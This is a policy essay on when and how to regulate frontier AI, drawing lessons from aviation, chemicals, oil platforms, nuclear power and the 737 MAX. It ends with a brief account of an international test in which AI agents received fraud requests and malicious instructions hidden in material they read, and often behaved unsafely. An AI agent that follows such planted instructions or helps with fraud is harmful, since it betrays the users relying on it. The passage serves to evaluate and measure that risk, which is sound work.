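In *Navigating Safety*, Amalberti divides the life of a technology into three phases, which together last between about 30 and a little over 100 years. In the creative phase, a few inventors work on a few prototypes and safety is not a priority. In the quality phase, which lasts for decades, companies standardise the product, sell it widely and correct its faults, and safety improves quickly as a by-product. In the late safety phase, progress slows, rules multiply, and accidents become rarer but harder for the public to accept. Eventually another technology replaces it.

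Blood transfusion went through the early part of this cycle after Karl Landsteiner discovered blood groups around 1900. Between 1910 and 1930, people set up collection networks and blood banks and worked out clinical uses. The heaviest safety rules came half a century later.

Frontier AI seems to be in the first two phases at once. Millions of people use the products, as in the quality phase. But according to Amalberti, companies in that phase move the inventors aside and restrain basic research so that engineers can perfect one design. In AI, inventors still run some of the companies, and the design keeps changing. This makes it harder for engineers to improve safety by perfecting one design, as they are supposed to in the quality phase. After they correct a fault in one model, its successor, trained differently, may have a new version of the fault or a different one.

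Amalberti advises safety managers, "Do not run ahead of the demand for safety". The book also claims that an over-ambitious safety strategy itself causes failures. For example, it can impose rules that people can't follow. Workers break them at once, managers tolerate it, and the official system gradually diverges from what people really do.

Amalberti's best evidence for this comes from courses that teach airline crews to work as a team. In 1993, France required its airlines to provide such courses, with detailed specifications and a short deadline. A 2006 study found that officials were certifying compliance erratically and that the courses varied greatly between companies. American officials had only recommended the training, yet by 1993 more than 70% of American airlines offered it, and a formal rule followed in 2001. The comparison is suggestive, but American airlines had started earlier,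 with United's programme beginning in 1982, so the United States may simply have been more ready for a rule.

A law that required AI developers to prove that their systems do not deceive would probably fail in the French way. Nobody has a method for proving this, so companies would submit whatever document the regulator would accept. Developers could, however, comply with a law that required them to report what they had tested and how.

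### What rules do to expertise

The other way an over-ambitious strategy can cause failures is by wearing away skill. Amalberti writes total safety as a simple sum:

total safety = controlled safety + managed safety

Nobody measures the two in common units, so the equation just restates the trade-off that Morel and colleagues described, in which more rules leave people with less practice in handling situations the rule-makers did not foresee.

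Suppose, using invented numbers, that experts working without rules successfully handle 90% of dangerous situations. With rules, staff handle 99% of the situations the rules cover but only 60% of the others, because they are out of practice. If the rules cover 95% of dangerous situations, overall success rises from 90% to about 97%. If they cover half, it falls to about 80%. On these assumptions, rules improve safety only if they cover more than about 77% of dangerous situations, which is more likely in a mature industry than in an immature one.

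The result depends on how much skill people lose. If staff still handled 90% of unforeseen situations, the rules would help at any level of coverage. Amalberti believes the loss is real and describes how aviation accepted it. In 1995, the crew of an Airbus A310 lost control after take-off from Bucharest, and another crew barely recovered the same type of aircraft near Paris. Both inquiries criticised the pilots' lack of training for such situations. But the authorities refused to bring back training in manual flying because they feared it would encourage pilots to depart from procedure. They relied on better warnings and automation instead. Amalberti knows of no way to keep the full benefit of both rules and improvisation.

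At an AI company, managed safety depends largely on the researchers who notice that a model is behaving strangely and work out why. If the law requires them to run a fixed set of tests that fills their week, they will have less time to look for anything else. This trade-off is a strong argument against detailed instructions for this kind of work, but a weaker one against limits on what a company may attempt. Such limits can keep people from learning a skill, but they also reduce the need for it, as with pilots who never fly through storms.

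### If the first accident could harm millions

The weakest part of the life cycle theory is its assumption that early accidents do little damage. Amalberti writes that they "generally kill their inventors" and have only limited effects on others, since prototypes are few and sometimes secret. If so, it is reasonable to let developers learn from a young technology's failures. The assumption holds for many kinds of AI research, where a failed experiment on a small model wastes little more than computing time. But it does not hold for a model that helps someone start an epidemic, or for a stolen model that criminals can copy indefinitely.

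Lowering the probability of failure isn't enough when one failure could kill a million people. As a rough comparison, a fishing boat with a crew of six and a 1 in 1,000 chance of being lost on a trip has an expected loss of 0.006 lives. If releasing an AI model had the same chance of causing a disaster that killed a million people, the expected loss would be 1,000 lives. Even at 1 in a million, the threshold of the ultra-safe model, the expected loss would be one life per release, about 170 times the boat's. Matching the boat would require a probability of 6 in a billion, which no test of a new technology could establish. The developer or the government therefore also has to reduce the damage that one failure can do, for instance by releasing the AI model to a small group first or by stockpiling vaccines.

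So the argument for waiting fails where an early accident could be catastrophic. But detailed rules wouldn't necessarily work there, because people still know just as little about the technology. Airline practice is useful here mainly as an example of refusing to operate in dangerous conditions. Authorities that grounded aircraft under a volcanic ash cloud didn't need to know how to fly through ash, but they did need to recognise it, and AI developers can't yet recognise every dangerous condition. A short list of conditions that rule out operation, each tied to a hazard people can already describe, is therefore more defensible than a full rulebook or no rules.

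### Building safety in from the start

Nuclear weapons are a clear historical exception to the life cycle's assumption, because even when the technology was new, a serious accident would have been intolerable. *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) describes how aircraft designers had once relied on "fly-fix-fly", investigating each crash, correcting the cause and flying again. The US Defense Department decided that this was too expensive for missiles and unacceptable for nuclear weapons.

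The Atlas missile helped to convince it. To save time, the Air Force built the missiles and their silos while it was still testing the design. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos within 18 months of the fleet becoming operational. Launches failed for several reasons, including decisions to go ahead despite warnings because the schedule was tight. The system was meant to last at least ten years, but repairs would have cost so much that the Air Force retired it after less than two. An AI company that builds products around a model before its testers have finished takes a similar risk.

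The method that came out of this period, System Safety, starts with the losses people want to avoid. Engineers identify the conditions that could lead to each loss, try to design them out, and control any that remain. During operation, they check that their assumptions still hold. Leveson says that designers make 70 to 90% of safety-related decisions at the concept stage, so waiting until operation and hoping flexible staff will cope is the most dangerous approach.

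In the theft of a model, for example, the loss is that criminals obtain a dangerous system. One condition that could lead to this loss is that a single employee can copy the model's files. A rule against copying them would leave that condition in place. A designer could remove it by building a network that can't send out that much data and requiring two people to approve any exception.

Leveson also suggests a way to avoid the trade-off between rules and skill. She argues that flexibility should be a property of the whole system, so designers should leave operators room to handle the unexpected and make sure that a mistake doesn't lead directly to disaster. If that works, some of the loss of skill that Amalberti describes is caused by poor design rather than by rules as such.

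The best case for the method is SUBSAFE, a US Navy programme that focuses on a submarine's ability to control and recover from flooding. The Navy created it after the *Thresher* sank in 1963. Before that, it had been losing a submarine in peacetime every two or three years. In the following 57 years, it lost none in the programme. The record is striking, but submarines also improved in other ways, and the Navy could delay a boat without losing business to a competitor. Leveson, who chose the cases, has also spent decades developing the method.

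AI is a harder problem because nobody can inspect a large model and reliably predict what it will do, whereas missile engineers understood the chemistry of their propellants. Developers can therefore apply Leveson's method more confidently to what surrounds the model, such as its permissions, the network it runs on and the people who can change it, than to the model's behaviour. Under this method, constraints should still come first and be based on an analysis of the hazards, because a fast-moving technology has too little past experience to base standards on.

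### Complexity and uncertainty

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways that nobody can fully foresee and are tightly coupled, meaning that one failure quickly causes the next. Such systems are hard to organise safely because people on the spot need freedom to use their judgement when parts interact unexpectedly, but tight coupling requires central control and immediate obedience. Adding safety devices can make matters worse, because each device is one more part that can interact with the others. Perrow concluded that society should give up some technologies, including nuclear power.

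A large model behaves in ways its makers don't foresee. How tightly coupled it is depends on its use. A researcher who asks a model to summarise an article can read the answer before acting on it. An agent, an AI system that acts by itself, may change thousands of records before anyone looks. Perrow's theory therefore supports slowing agents down and separating the systems they can reach, whatever other rules apply. The theory is less useful as a forecast, because it gives no accident rate and one can always say that the inevitable accident has not happened yet. The submarine record shows that a complex and tightly coupled system can go for decades without the accident its designers fear most.

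Gudela Grote, a psychologist who studies work and organisations, asks how much uncertainty a task contains and what an organisation should do about it. The organisation can reduce uncertainty through standard procedures and automation, absorb it by giving local staff authority and quick feedback, or create it on purpose by encouraging experiments within set boundaries. A surgical team may do all three in a week as it performs a routine operation, handles an emergency and tries out new equipment.

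On this view, asking whether frontier AI needs fixed rules is too broad, because the answer differs between tasks in the same company. That is persuasive, but it leaves open who decides how uncertain a task is. A company that wants freedom will describe work as exploratory that a nervous regulator would call routine. The hardest tasks, such as releasing a powerful new model, need strict reliability and rapid adaptation at the same time, a combination Perrow thought organisations could not manage.

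### Where approval before release fits badly

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) draws on the US Food and Drug Administration to identify what officials need to know about a product before approving its release. The FDA requires testing and can veto a product. Aviation-style certification has the same two features, so the paper's findings apply to it too.

Drug approval works because the regulator knows what it is approving. A drug's molecule stays the same, so results from thousands of patients can be combined. But an AI model's customers can train it further or connect it to new tools. Either change may alter the risk, and it is unclear when the altered system counts as a new product. Drug regulators also know where to look for harm. They have measured liver damage for decades, and it occurs often enough in trials for statistical analysis. AI catastrophe has no comparable indicator.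 Testers who attack a model to find its weaknesses mostly try what they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that financial supervisors ran before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

Aviation-style approval fits frontier AI poorly mainly because the risk begins before anyone applies for approval. A thief can steal and use an unreleased model, whereas a failed drug left on a shelf harms nobody. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether officials should also approve large training runs or the data centres where companies store their models. Aviation's certificates cover finished aircraft, so they offer little guidance on that question.

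Supervision would be difficult too. More than 60,000 people work as bank examiners for American government agencies, and nothing similar exists for AI. Even the drug regulator struggles to enforce its conditions. Five years after it approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to study those drugs further. But having few AI companies to supervise would help. Carpenter and Ezell suspected that approval works best with a few large firms, and the Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers, few enough to meet that condition for now.

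Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval might not yet exist, and that lighter rules could help create them. American drug law began in 1906 with inspections and the power to remove products, and added review before sale in the 1930s. But their account of how approval works also supports moving sooner. Companies test more when a regulator can refuse approval, and the regulator can use that power to insist on good tests. If officials wait for mature tests before they get a veto, they give up one of the main incentives for developing those tests. Carpenter and Ezell also concede that the most catastrophic risks may call for strict rules first, because the world may struggle to recover from such a disaster and learn from it.

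### Sorting one company's work

A company about to train and release its most capable model might have to protect the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run a copy), carry out the training run, develop new tests, release the model to the public and operate an agent inside customers' computer systems. Amalberti and colleagues offer a way to match such activities to safety models. The ultra-safe model suits stable, well-defined work in which people can refuse unsuitable conditions. The high-reliability model suits varied work that has to go ahead even in unsuitable conditions. The craft model is reasonable for new work whose failures stay small. The choice also has to take into account how large and how reversible the harm could be, for the reasons that nuclear weapons illustrate.

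Protecting an AI system's weights belongs in the ultra-safe model. The task hardly changes from one system to the next, few people need access, refusing a request does little harm, and a theft can't be undone. The company can require two approvals for every transfer and train its security staff to a common standard, so that protection doesn't depend on who is on duty. Attackers change their methods, so the people who hunt for intruders need the freedom of a high-reliability team, but that freedom should not extend to the rule on who may copy the weights.

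The training run suits the high-reliability model. Because each run brings new problems, a fixed manual would soon be wrong, but a lone expert with full discretion would be dangerous. The team should share what it sees, adapt its plan together and let any member call for a pause. The decision to begin can follow a fixed rule, because someone outside the team can check beforehand that the weights will be secure and that the conditions for stopping are in writing. If either is missing, the run should wait, just as an aircraft may not take off without its required equipment.

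Research on new tests is craft work. Few people know how to do it, nobody knows which methods will last, and a failed test usually wastes only time. The life cycle's assumption about early accidents holds here, and detailed rules would do the most harm. But a researcher who removes a model's safeguards to see what it could do has made something dangerous, and should work on an isolated system under strict procedures. Failure also becomes more serious once a test is no longer experimental and a company relies on its result to justify a release, because a bad test can then let a dangerous model through.

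The public release of an AI model falls between the high-reliability and ultra-safe approaches to safety. If the company offers the model through its own service, it can start with a few customers, watch for trouble and withdraw the model if necessary. This suits a high-reliability team, since the tests still need a good deal of interpretation. If the company publishes the weights, it can never withdraw them, so it should follow the ultra-safe approach for a model that might be dangerous and release the weights only after meeting every condition. In both cases, the people who can block a release should not have bonuses that depend on it.

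The agent is the closest thing in the company to an airline flight because it repeats similar tasks many times a day, so the company can gather records, set limits and improve them. The ultra-safe model suits its permissions, which cover the systems it may enter, the money it may spend and the actions that need a person's approval. Within those limits it has to improvise, because customers pay for an agent that can deal with situations nobody described in advance. Leveson's approach would put the limits in the customer's access controls, where they still work if the agent misunderstands or ignores an instruction. But the customer controls those, and Carpenter and Ezell point out that businesses deploying a model often have less expertise than its developer and can't see important information about it. An airline has the manufacturer's data when it chooses its own weather limits, while a small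 business that gives an agent access to its accounts may have neither the data nor anyone who could interpret it.

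## What the history of aviation and other industries shows

Early aviation shows that fixed rules can suit a young industry. The United States began licensing pilots and aircraft in 1927, less than 24 years after the Wright brothers' first powered flight, and engineers went on to change almost everything about how aircraft were built. But the first rules covered much less than airline rules do now. They determined who could fly and in which aircraft, and left most of the flying to the pilot's judgement.

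### From the air mail to the first federal rules

The US Post Office began flying mail in 1918. Its pilots sat in open cockpits and navigated by maps strapped to their legs, and mechanics made the aircraft safer by trial and error. USPS (2016), the Postal Service's staff news site, reports that 32 pilots had been killed by 1927, while Atlas Obscura's *The Pilots Who Risked Their Lives to Deliver the Mail* gives 35 by 1926.

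This was craft work, except that the pilots lacked a fishing skipper's authority. In November 1918, two pilots judged the fog too thick for takeoff, and the field's manager agreed. Otto Praeger, the official in charge, ordered the mail to start "without a minute's delay". One pilot tried but soon turned back, and Praeger fired both pilots, according to HistoryNet. In July 1919, after two weeks with 15 crashes and two deaths, another pilot refused to take off from the same field in fog. Refusing to fly in bad conditions, which could get a pilot fired in 1918, is now the most distinctive part of airline safety.

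The Post Office then wrote its own rules. It tested its pilots, required 500 hours of flying experience, and set up inspections and preventive maintenance. Instruments, ground beacons and lighted emergency fields made night flying routine, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Air Mail Fiasco*, and in 1922 the service went a whole year without a fatal accident. In 1919 it lost one life for roughly every 115,000 miles flown. By 1924 it lost one for every 463,000 miles, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, a former advisory agency of the US Congress. *Transportation and communication in the United States 1925* records one fatal accident in about 2.5 million miles. These counts are small, and a second fatal accident would have halved the last figure, but the improvement since 1919 is too large to be only luck.

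The Office of Technology Assessment credits the Post Office's rules for its lower death rate. Other commercial flyers had one death per 13,500 miles in 1924, 34 times the Post Office's rate. That comparison overstates the rules' effect, because other commercial flyers dusted crops, took aerial photographs and smuggled liquor, while mail pilots followed known routes with lights along them. Still, the Post Office had standardised part of an immature activity before Congress passed any aviation safety law. It did so by setting rules for what it already understood, such as how much experience a pilot needed and how often to service an engine.

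Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, called aviation "the only industry that favors it be regulated by the government". The archivist Charles Downs considers this not quite accurate in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*. Manufacturers distrusted one another, the aviation lobby often could not agree, and several bills failed in Congress. But many companies did want federal rules. The FAA's history *William P. MacCracken, Jr* describes people with commercial interests in air transport pushing the government for safety standards. They did so because the public was sceptical, airlines had no liability insurance, and states and towns were passing a patchwork of their own laws. AI companies that ask Congress for one federal law in place of many state laws have a similar motive.

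Congress finally passed the Air Commerce Act in May 1926, after a board under the banker Dwight Morrow heard 99 witnesses, half of them fliers, and reported in little more than a month. The act contained little technical detail, but it gave the Commerce Department power to license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents. The department issued its first regulations on the last day of that year, with much help from manufacturers, operators and insurers. An expert committee started by Hoover had warned beforehand that no first law could be perfect. Congress therefore delegated the power to make rules before anyone knew what most of the rules should be, a power that Anthropic's leaked bill withheld.

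The department began with identification numbers, licences for pilots and mechanics, medical examinations and basic traffic rules. In 1927 it set minimum engineering standards and began flight-testing one aircraft of each type. Transport pilots needed only 100 hours of solo flying, and industrial pilots 50. The Post Office had required 500, so the legal minimum was well below the best operator's standard. It could hardly hold back the leading operators, but it could remove some of the worst pilots.

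Other parts of the airline system arrived much later. The department started to certify airlines in 1930 and tightened its limits on pilots' hours in 1934. It was reluctant to publish its findings on individual accidents, because it had to promote the industry as well as regulate it, until Congress amended the law in 1934. Courses that teach crews to work as a team date from the 1980s. American aviation built its institutions first, then took half a century to develop the way of working that people now associate with airlines.

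### What happened to the accident rate

Flying became safer after 1926, but not steadily, and the early figures can't support strong conclusions. According to Commerce Department figures for the second half of 1929, reported by Time, someone flying 10,000 miles a year on scheduled routes could expect to die in the 106th year, and someone flying the same distance on sightseeing and casual trips in the 37th. Scheduled flying was already about three times as safe as those other trips before the department began certifying airlines.

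As the department added rules on crews, weather and minimum altitudes, the death rate per passenger-mile halved between 1930 and 1932. It later more than doubled, from 4.78 deaths per 100 million passenger-miles in 1935 to 10.1 in 1936. A run of crashes, one of which killed a senator, cast doubt on the rules, and budget cuts had left the department short of inspectors. Congress set up a new authority in 1938. Time's *Safety Upstairs* reported nine passenger deaths in about 733 million passenger-miles for 1939, or 1.2 per 100 million. This eightfold improvement since 1936 is weak evidence that the new authority made flying safer, because the authority was only about a year old and the number of deaths in any one year depends on a handful of crashes. Annual deaths still varied widely decades later, with one in 1980 and 526 in 1985, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S.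 Air Carrier Safety Data*.

The fall in airline accidents and deaths in the 1960s was too large and lasted too long to be noise. American airlines had 44 deaths per 100 million aircraft-miles in 1960, 17 in 1965 and 5 in 1970. Boeing data cited by the Flight Safety Foundation show that jets had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than five in 1969. *Airline Safety*, an analysis of death risk per flight, found that the large American domestic airlines were ten times safer in 1977–86 than in the early 1960s. For 2025, IATA counted eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights, about 0.2 per million.

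Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency, later the FAA, in 1958, after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon. The agency strengthened the rules on training and equipment despite intense opposition from industry organisations, which suggests that an industry's early request for regulation is a poor guide to its later attitude. But jets and better air traffic control arrived in the same years, so nobody can say how much of the improvement the rules produced. Engineering alone can have large effects. Airbus' *Accident Rates* reports that aircraft whose computers stop pilots from exceeding safe limits have a 91% lower rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents than the previous generation. Airbus sells such aircraft, and newer aircraft differ in other ways too, but a gap that size is hard to dismiss. Rules and engineering also overlap. In the 1930s, regulators required multi-engine aircraft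 to be able to fly with one engine stopped, so designers had to make that possible.

The American record is therefore poor evidence that rules made flying safe, but much better evidence that early rules don't have to stop a technology from developing. Pressurised cabins, jet engines and automatic flight controls all came after 1926. The early rules were minimal and expanded with the industry, which left room for these advances.

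Aviation's safety standards, however, developed in a way that frontier AI could not safely copy. The Office of Technology Assessment found that stricter standards usually followed a well-publicised crash and public anger, and seldom came from the regulator's own initiative. This was workable in aviation because each crash killed a limited number of people. If an AI regulator waited for a disaster like the Grand Canyon collision before dealing with biological weapons, that disaster might be an epidemic.

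### Why the public forgave aircraft and not airships

Most people tolerated all these aircraft accidents because the technology was improving quickly and they had hopes for it. Amalberti compares this with the fate of the airship. For almost 30 years, hydrogen-filled airships, above all those of the German company Zeppelin, were the leading way to carry passengers and freight by air. Then the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937 (the book has 1936), killing 36 people, and the airship business ended. Yet from 1935 to 1955, Amalberti writes, scheduled aircraft were objectively more dangerous than the last Zeppelins.

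Amalberti gives no accident figures for this comparison, and "the last Zeppelins" is a favourable choice of example. The German passenger airships had a good record until the fire, but the US Navy lost the *Shenandoah* in a storm in 1925, and the British R101 crashed in 1930, killing 48 people. Aircraft were also faster and did not need a flammable gas to stay up, so passengers may have chosen them for their usefulness as much as out of hope.

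Tolerance of the machine did not extend to the authorities. The crashes of the mid-1930s brought down the regulatory system but didn't stop people flying, and traffic rose by about 40% in 1939. People also became less tolerant as flying became safer. After four airliner accidents in August 2005, some French charter passengers refused to board when the crew told them about a malfunction, although the airlines were by then following the rules more strictly than before. Two years later, some of these airlines had gone back to telling passengers as little as possible.

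The public has high hopes for AI, so it may forgive many ordinary failures and give developers time to learn from them. That tolerance doesn't make the risk acceptable, because people who never chose to use AI would also bear it. A single disaster could also threaten AI companies. The *Hindenburg* disaster, which was filmed and killed 36 people, ended an airship industry that had operated for decades.

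### Chemicals, oil platforms and reactors

In July 1976, a runaway reaction at a chemical plant near Seveso, in northern Italy, released a cloud containing dioxin over the surrounding towns. Nobody died immediately, but hundreds of people had to leave their homes, many children developed a disfiguring skin disease, and residents waited more than a week to learn what the poison was. A 1982 European directive required companies with large quantities of dangerous substances to identify how a major accident could happen, show the authorities how they would prevent it, and plan for an emergency with the people living nearby.

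These rules came too late, since the industry was decades old and chemists had long known that such reactions could run out of control. The directive sensibly required each plant to analyse its own hazards instead of prescribing one design for thousands of different processes. But it was incomplete, and in 1996 lawmakers replaced it with a version that put more emphasis on how companies managed safety and on what others could build near a plant. Frontier AI companies resemble the chemical industry before 1976 in that outsiders who might be harmed often have no right to know what is inside.

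The oil industry had safety rules before its disaster, but they were the wrong kind. The Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea exploded in July 1988, killing 167 men. Workers on one shift had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance, and the next shift started the pump without knowing this. Vincent and Amalberti distinguish drilling for oil, which necessarily involves embracing risk, from processing it, where companies can keep the risk low. The first explosion came from processing equipment, so the accident happened in the kind of work that fixed procedures suit. The platform had a system of written permits for maintenance, but staff had let it deteriorate.

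Lord Cullen's public inquiry, which reported in 1990, criticised the company and the government's inspectors, who had visited the platform weeks before the disaster and found little wrong. Existing regulations specified in detail what equipment operators had to carry, and inspectors checked for it. Cullen recommended that each operator present a safety case for its own platform, and that the regulator move out of the energy department, which was also responsible for promoting production. Britain adopted both recommendations and replaced many detailed rules with goals, such as protecting the crew long enough for them to escape. Each operator then had to show how it would meet those goals.

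No accident on a British platform has since killed nearly as many people. Disasters on that scale were already rare, though, so the absence of another is only weak evidence that safety cases work. Safety cases can also fail, as one did for a British military Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing 14 people. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that its safety case had become a paperwork exercise, based from the start on the assumption that the plane was safe. An AI developer writing a safety case for a model it badly wants to release would be tempted to make the same assumption, and a regulator would need enough expertise to notice.

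Nuclear power is the only one of the three industries that had strict licensing almost from the start. From 1954, an American company could not build or run a reactor without federal permission. Utilities still ordered dozens of reactors in the 1960s, so early approval rules need not prevent an industry from growing if it has customers and government support. The choice of design did narrow early, however. *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990), by the economist Robin Cowan, traces the dominance of the light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water for cooling, to the US Navy, which wanted a compact reactor for submarines. Engineers then had more experience with that design than with any other, so the first civilian plant used it too, and subsidies and cut-price contracts spread it further. Each new plant added experience and widened the design's lead over gas-cooled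 and heavy-water reactors, which might have turned out better with the same investment.

Regulators reinforced this lock-in, though they did not cause it. In 1971, the US Atomic Energy Commission adopted general design criteria written for water-cooled plants, and anyone with a different reactor had to argue about which criteria applied. The criteria also reflected the accident experts then feared most, a large pipe suddenly breaking. But at Three Mile Island in 1979, a small valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. So the problem was that the technical rules were too closely tied to one design and one accident, not that licensing came too early.

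Compute thresholds for AI have a similar weakness, because they suit today's usual method, the large training run, and could miss a dangerous model built another way. Procurement deserves as much attention as regulation, because governments and large customers that buy heavily from developers using one approach could reduce the variety of approaches long before a legislature does.

Four industries are too few to support a general law about when rules should arrive, and they were not chosen at random. People study aviation, chemicals, oil and nuclear power because these industries survived and recorded their lessons. Technologies that strict rules stopped early, or that never needed rules, left few records. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and argues that such comparisons can be useful even when the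 technologies differ greatly, for instance by showing why a policy that worked in one would fail in the other. Used this way, the four histories are most valuable as a list of mistakes, one of which recurs in three of them. The American aviation department, the British energy department and the Atomic Energy Commission each had to promote the industry they regulated, and governments eventually changed or ended each arrangement. A government that wants its own AI companies to win a race may put its regulator in the same position.

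### The 737 MAX and private evaluators

American officials have relied on the aviation industry to do some of their checking since at least 1940, when they let flight instructors certify new pilots. After the Second World War, they left manufacturers to ensure that most aircraft parts met the standards. The Office of Technology Assessment found that officials relied on the industry most when the government was short of money, inspectors and technical expertise. Accident rates fell greatly over the same decades, so delegating checks does not by itself make aircraft dangerous.

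The Boeing 737 MAX shows how aviation's safety model can fail. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and when that sensor failed, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Two aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

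The FAA had delegated much of the safety assessment to Boeing's own employees, who acted on the agency's behalf. During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, and later inquiries found that important FAA staff did not understand the change. Boeing also persuaded the agency to let it omit MCAS from the pilots' manual. Airlines wanted an aircraft that their existing 737 pilots could fly with little new training, so Boeing had a commercial reason to present the software as a minor feature.

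The power to ground aircraft did not help in time either. In December 2018, after the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. After the second crash, China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the United States did. An authority may hesitate to use its powers, especially against a national champion, so it helped that other authorities could act independently.

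In 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it and to review the main safety assumptions behind new and critical features before delegating the work. This makes sense for aircraft because most consist of parts that engineers have certified many times before. The same rule would leave little to delegate in frontier AI, where nearly every important feature is new.

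The MAX case is the strongest evidence against letting developers assess themselves, or letting evaluators vouch for their own qualifications, as Anthropic's leaked bill would have. It is weaker evidence against using evaluators the developer does not employ. But independence alone would not have been enough, because FAA officials were independent of Boeing and still didn't know what the software could do. AI evaluators would need a right to be told about late changes to a model, and the regulator would need staff able to question the evaluators' reports.

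### How aviation treats its own immature technology

Electric air taxis, small aircraft that take off vertically and then fly on wings, show how aviation handles new machines. They fit neither the rules for aeroplanes nor those for helicopters. The FAA is regulating them before the technology matures, under a provision for unusual aircraft. It assembles requirements for each design from several existing sets of rules and adds new ones where those leave gaps.

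*Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes how the FAA and a manufacturer negotiate certification through documents called issue papers. They first agree on which standards the design must meet, then on how the manufacturer will show that it meets them. The first stage takes longest because the manufacturer has to propose criteria and support them with a large amount of reliability data. In the meantime, a company can test its aircraft under special certificates, but it generally can't use those aircraft for airline service. In December 2025, a congressional subcommittee chairman complained that no manufacturer yet had a certified design.

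The technical criteria here can change, but the regulator always keeps its veto. This partly addresses the worry about freezing an immature practice, since a regulator can require approval before use without first writing a complete rulebook. But the process is slow, and delay matters more for an AI model than for an aircraft, which will still be worth selling after years of certification.

Congress is considering a bill to speed up the process, which passed a Senate committee in July 2026 with three votes against. The bill would require the FAA to publish expected timetables, though the committee added an amendment clarifying that they are not binding. It also calls for guidance on delegating more of the work, which would separate routine findings from those critical to safety. Given the 737 MAX crashes, it matters a great deal who decides which findings are critical.

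Machine learning is a harder case because it undermines aviation's method of approving software. The main standard, DO-178C, requires developers of the most critical software to trace every requirement to the lines of code that carry it out and the tests that check it. Code that serves no requirement counts as a fault even if it works. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, explains why this tracing fails for a neural network. The network's behaviour comes from training data and millions or billions of numerical weights, and engineers cannot identify which weights carry out a given requirement.

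Randomness is only part of the problem. Zietsman, who is promoting his own framework, puts much of the blame on it because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. But the Aerospace Industries Association's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* points out that a model can be fixed and deterministic once training ends. Even then, engineers know only how often it gave the right result on the examples they tried. They can't trace why, so they can't rule out a strange result on a new one.

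Regulators and standards bodies are replacing the lost traceability with other evidence. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed guidance on trustworthy AI, and the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE are writing a joint standard, known in Europe as ED-324, with a target date of December 2026. According to Zietsman, developers following the new standard would have to fully define the conditions in which the system will operate, record where the data and the model came from, and show statistical limits on the system's errors. For a camera system that recognises runways, for example, the developer would have to specify the light, weather and approach angles in which it may be used, then show that its data covered them.

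These bodies will broadly accept models that developers have trained, tested and frozen before flight. They exclude models that keep learning in service, because such a model could drift from the approved version. The FAA's 2024 roadmap on AI safety makes the same distinction. EASA's guidance from that year covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and postpones those that would act with little human supervision. The manufacturers' association agrees that regulators should start with low-risk uses. It also argues that current certification largely suits frozen models. That argument serves its members' interests and is hard to reconcile with the effort that the standards bodies are putting into new methods.

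Frontier models are also frozen for a time, but developers replace them often, and customers connect them to new tools. Aviation has a rule for such changes in DO-330, its standard for the software tools that engineers use in certification. If a tool changes, someone must work out which earlier evidence still holds and redo the rest. If only the environment it runs in changes, the applicant must show that the new one is equivalent. Approval lapses without this evidence. An AI regulator could apply the same rule to a company that gives an approved model access to a customer's bank account.

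The manufacturers also want officials to judge an AI component by its role in the aircraft rather than regulate the model itself. That works for a runway camera, which has one job and known limits. A general-purpose model has no single job, and some of its worst dangers, such as theft or help with a biological weapon, don't depend on the product a customer builds with it. Aviation's methods could govern many specific uses of frontier AI, but aviation regulators have never certified a machine whose purpose wasn't specified first.

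## Whether AI safety tests are consistent enough to write into rules

A frontier model has no single stated purpose, so a regulator deciding whether to approve one would have to rely mainly on tests of its capabilities and behavior. Aviation has tests that regulators can rely on for such decisions. For more than half a century, American rules have required the maker of a large airliner to show that everyone on board can get out within 90 seconds, in the dark, with no more than half the exits usable.

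The evacuation test has four properties that make it fit for a law, and few AI evaluations have even two of them. Its procedure is fixed, so the manufacturer can't pick an easier one. Another tester who repeated it should get much the same result. The pass mark reflects a real harm, because a cabin fire can kill everyone within minutes. The test has also stayed useful for much longer than it takes to write a rule, since people don't get out of their seats any faster than they did in the 1960s.

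### How far scores move between testers

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few large attempts to find out how much test scores depend on how people run the test. The European Commission and government bodies from eight countries took part, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

In one half of the exercise, two unnamed models acted as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were requests to commit fraud, while others had a malicious instruction hidden in material the agent had to read. The larger model behaved safely in 33 to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one in 14 to 35%. Some of this spread is noise, because with 156 tasks chance can move a score by about eight points either way, and the testers ran each combination of model and language only once. Reducing the chance error to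 one point would take about 9,500 tasks.

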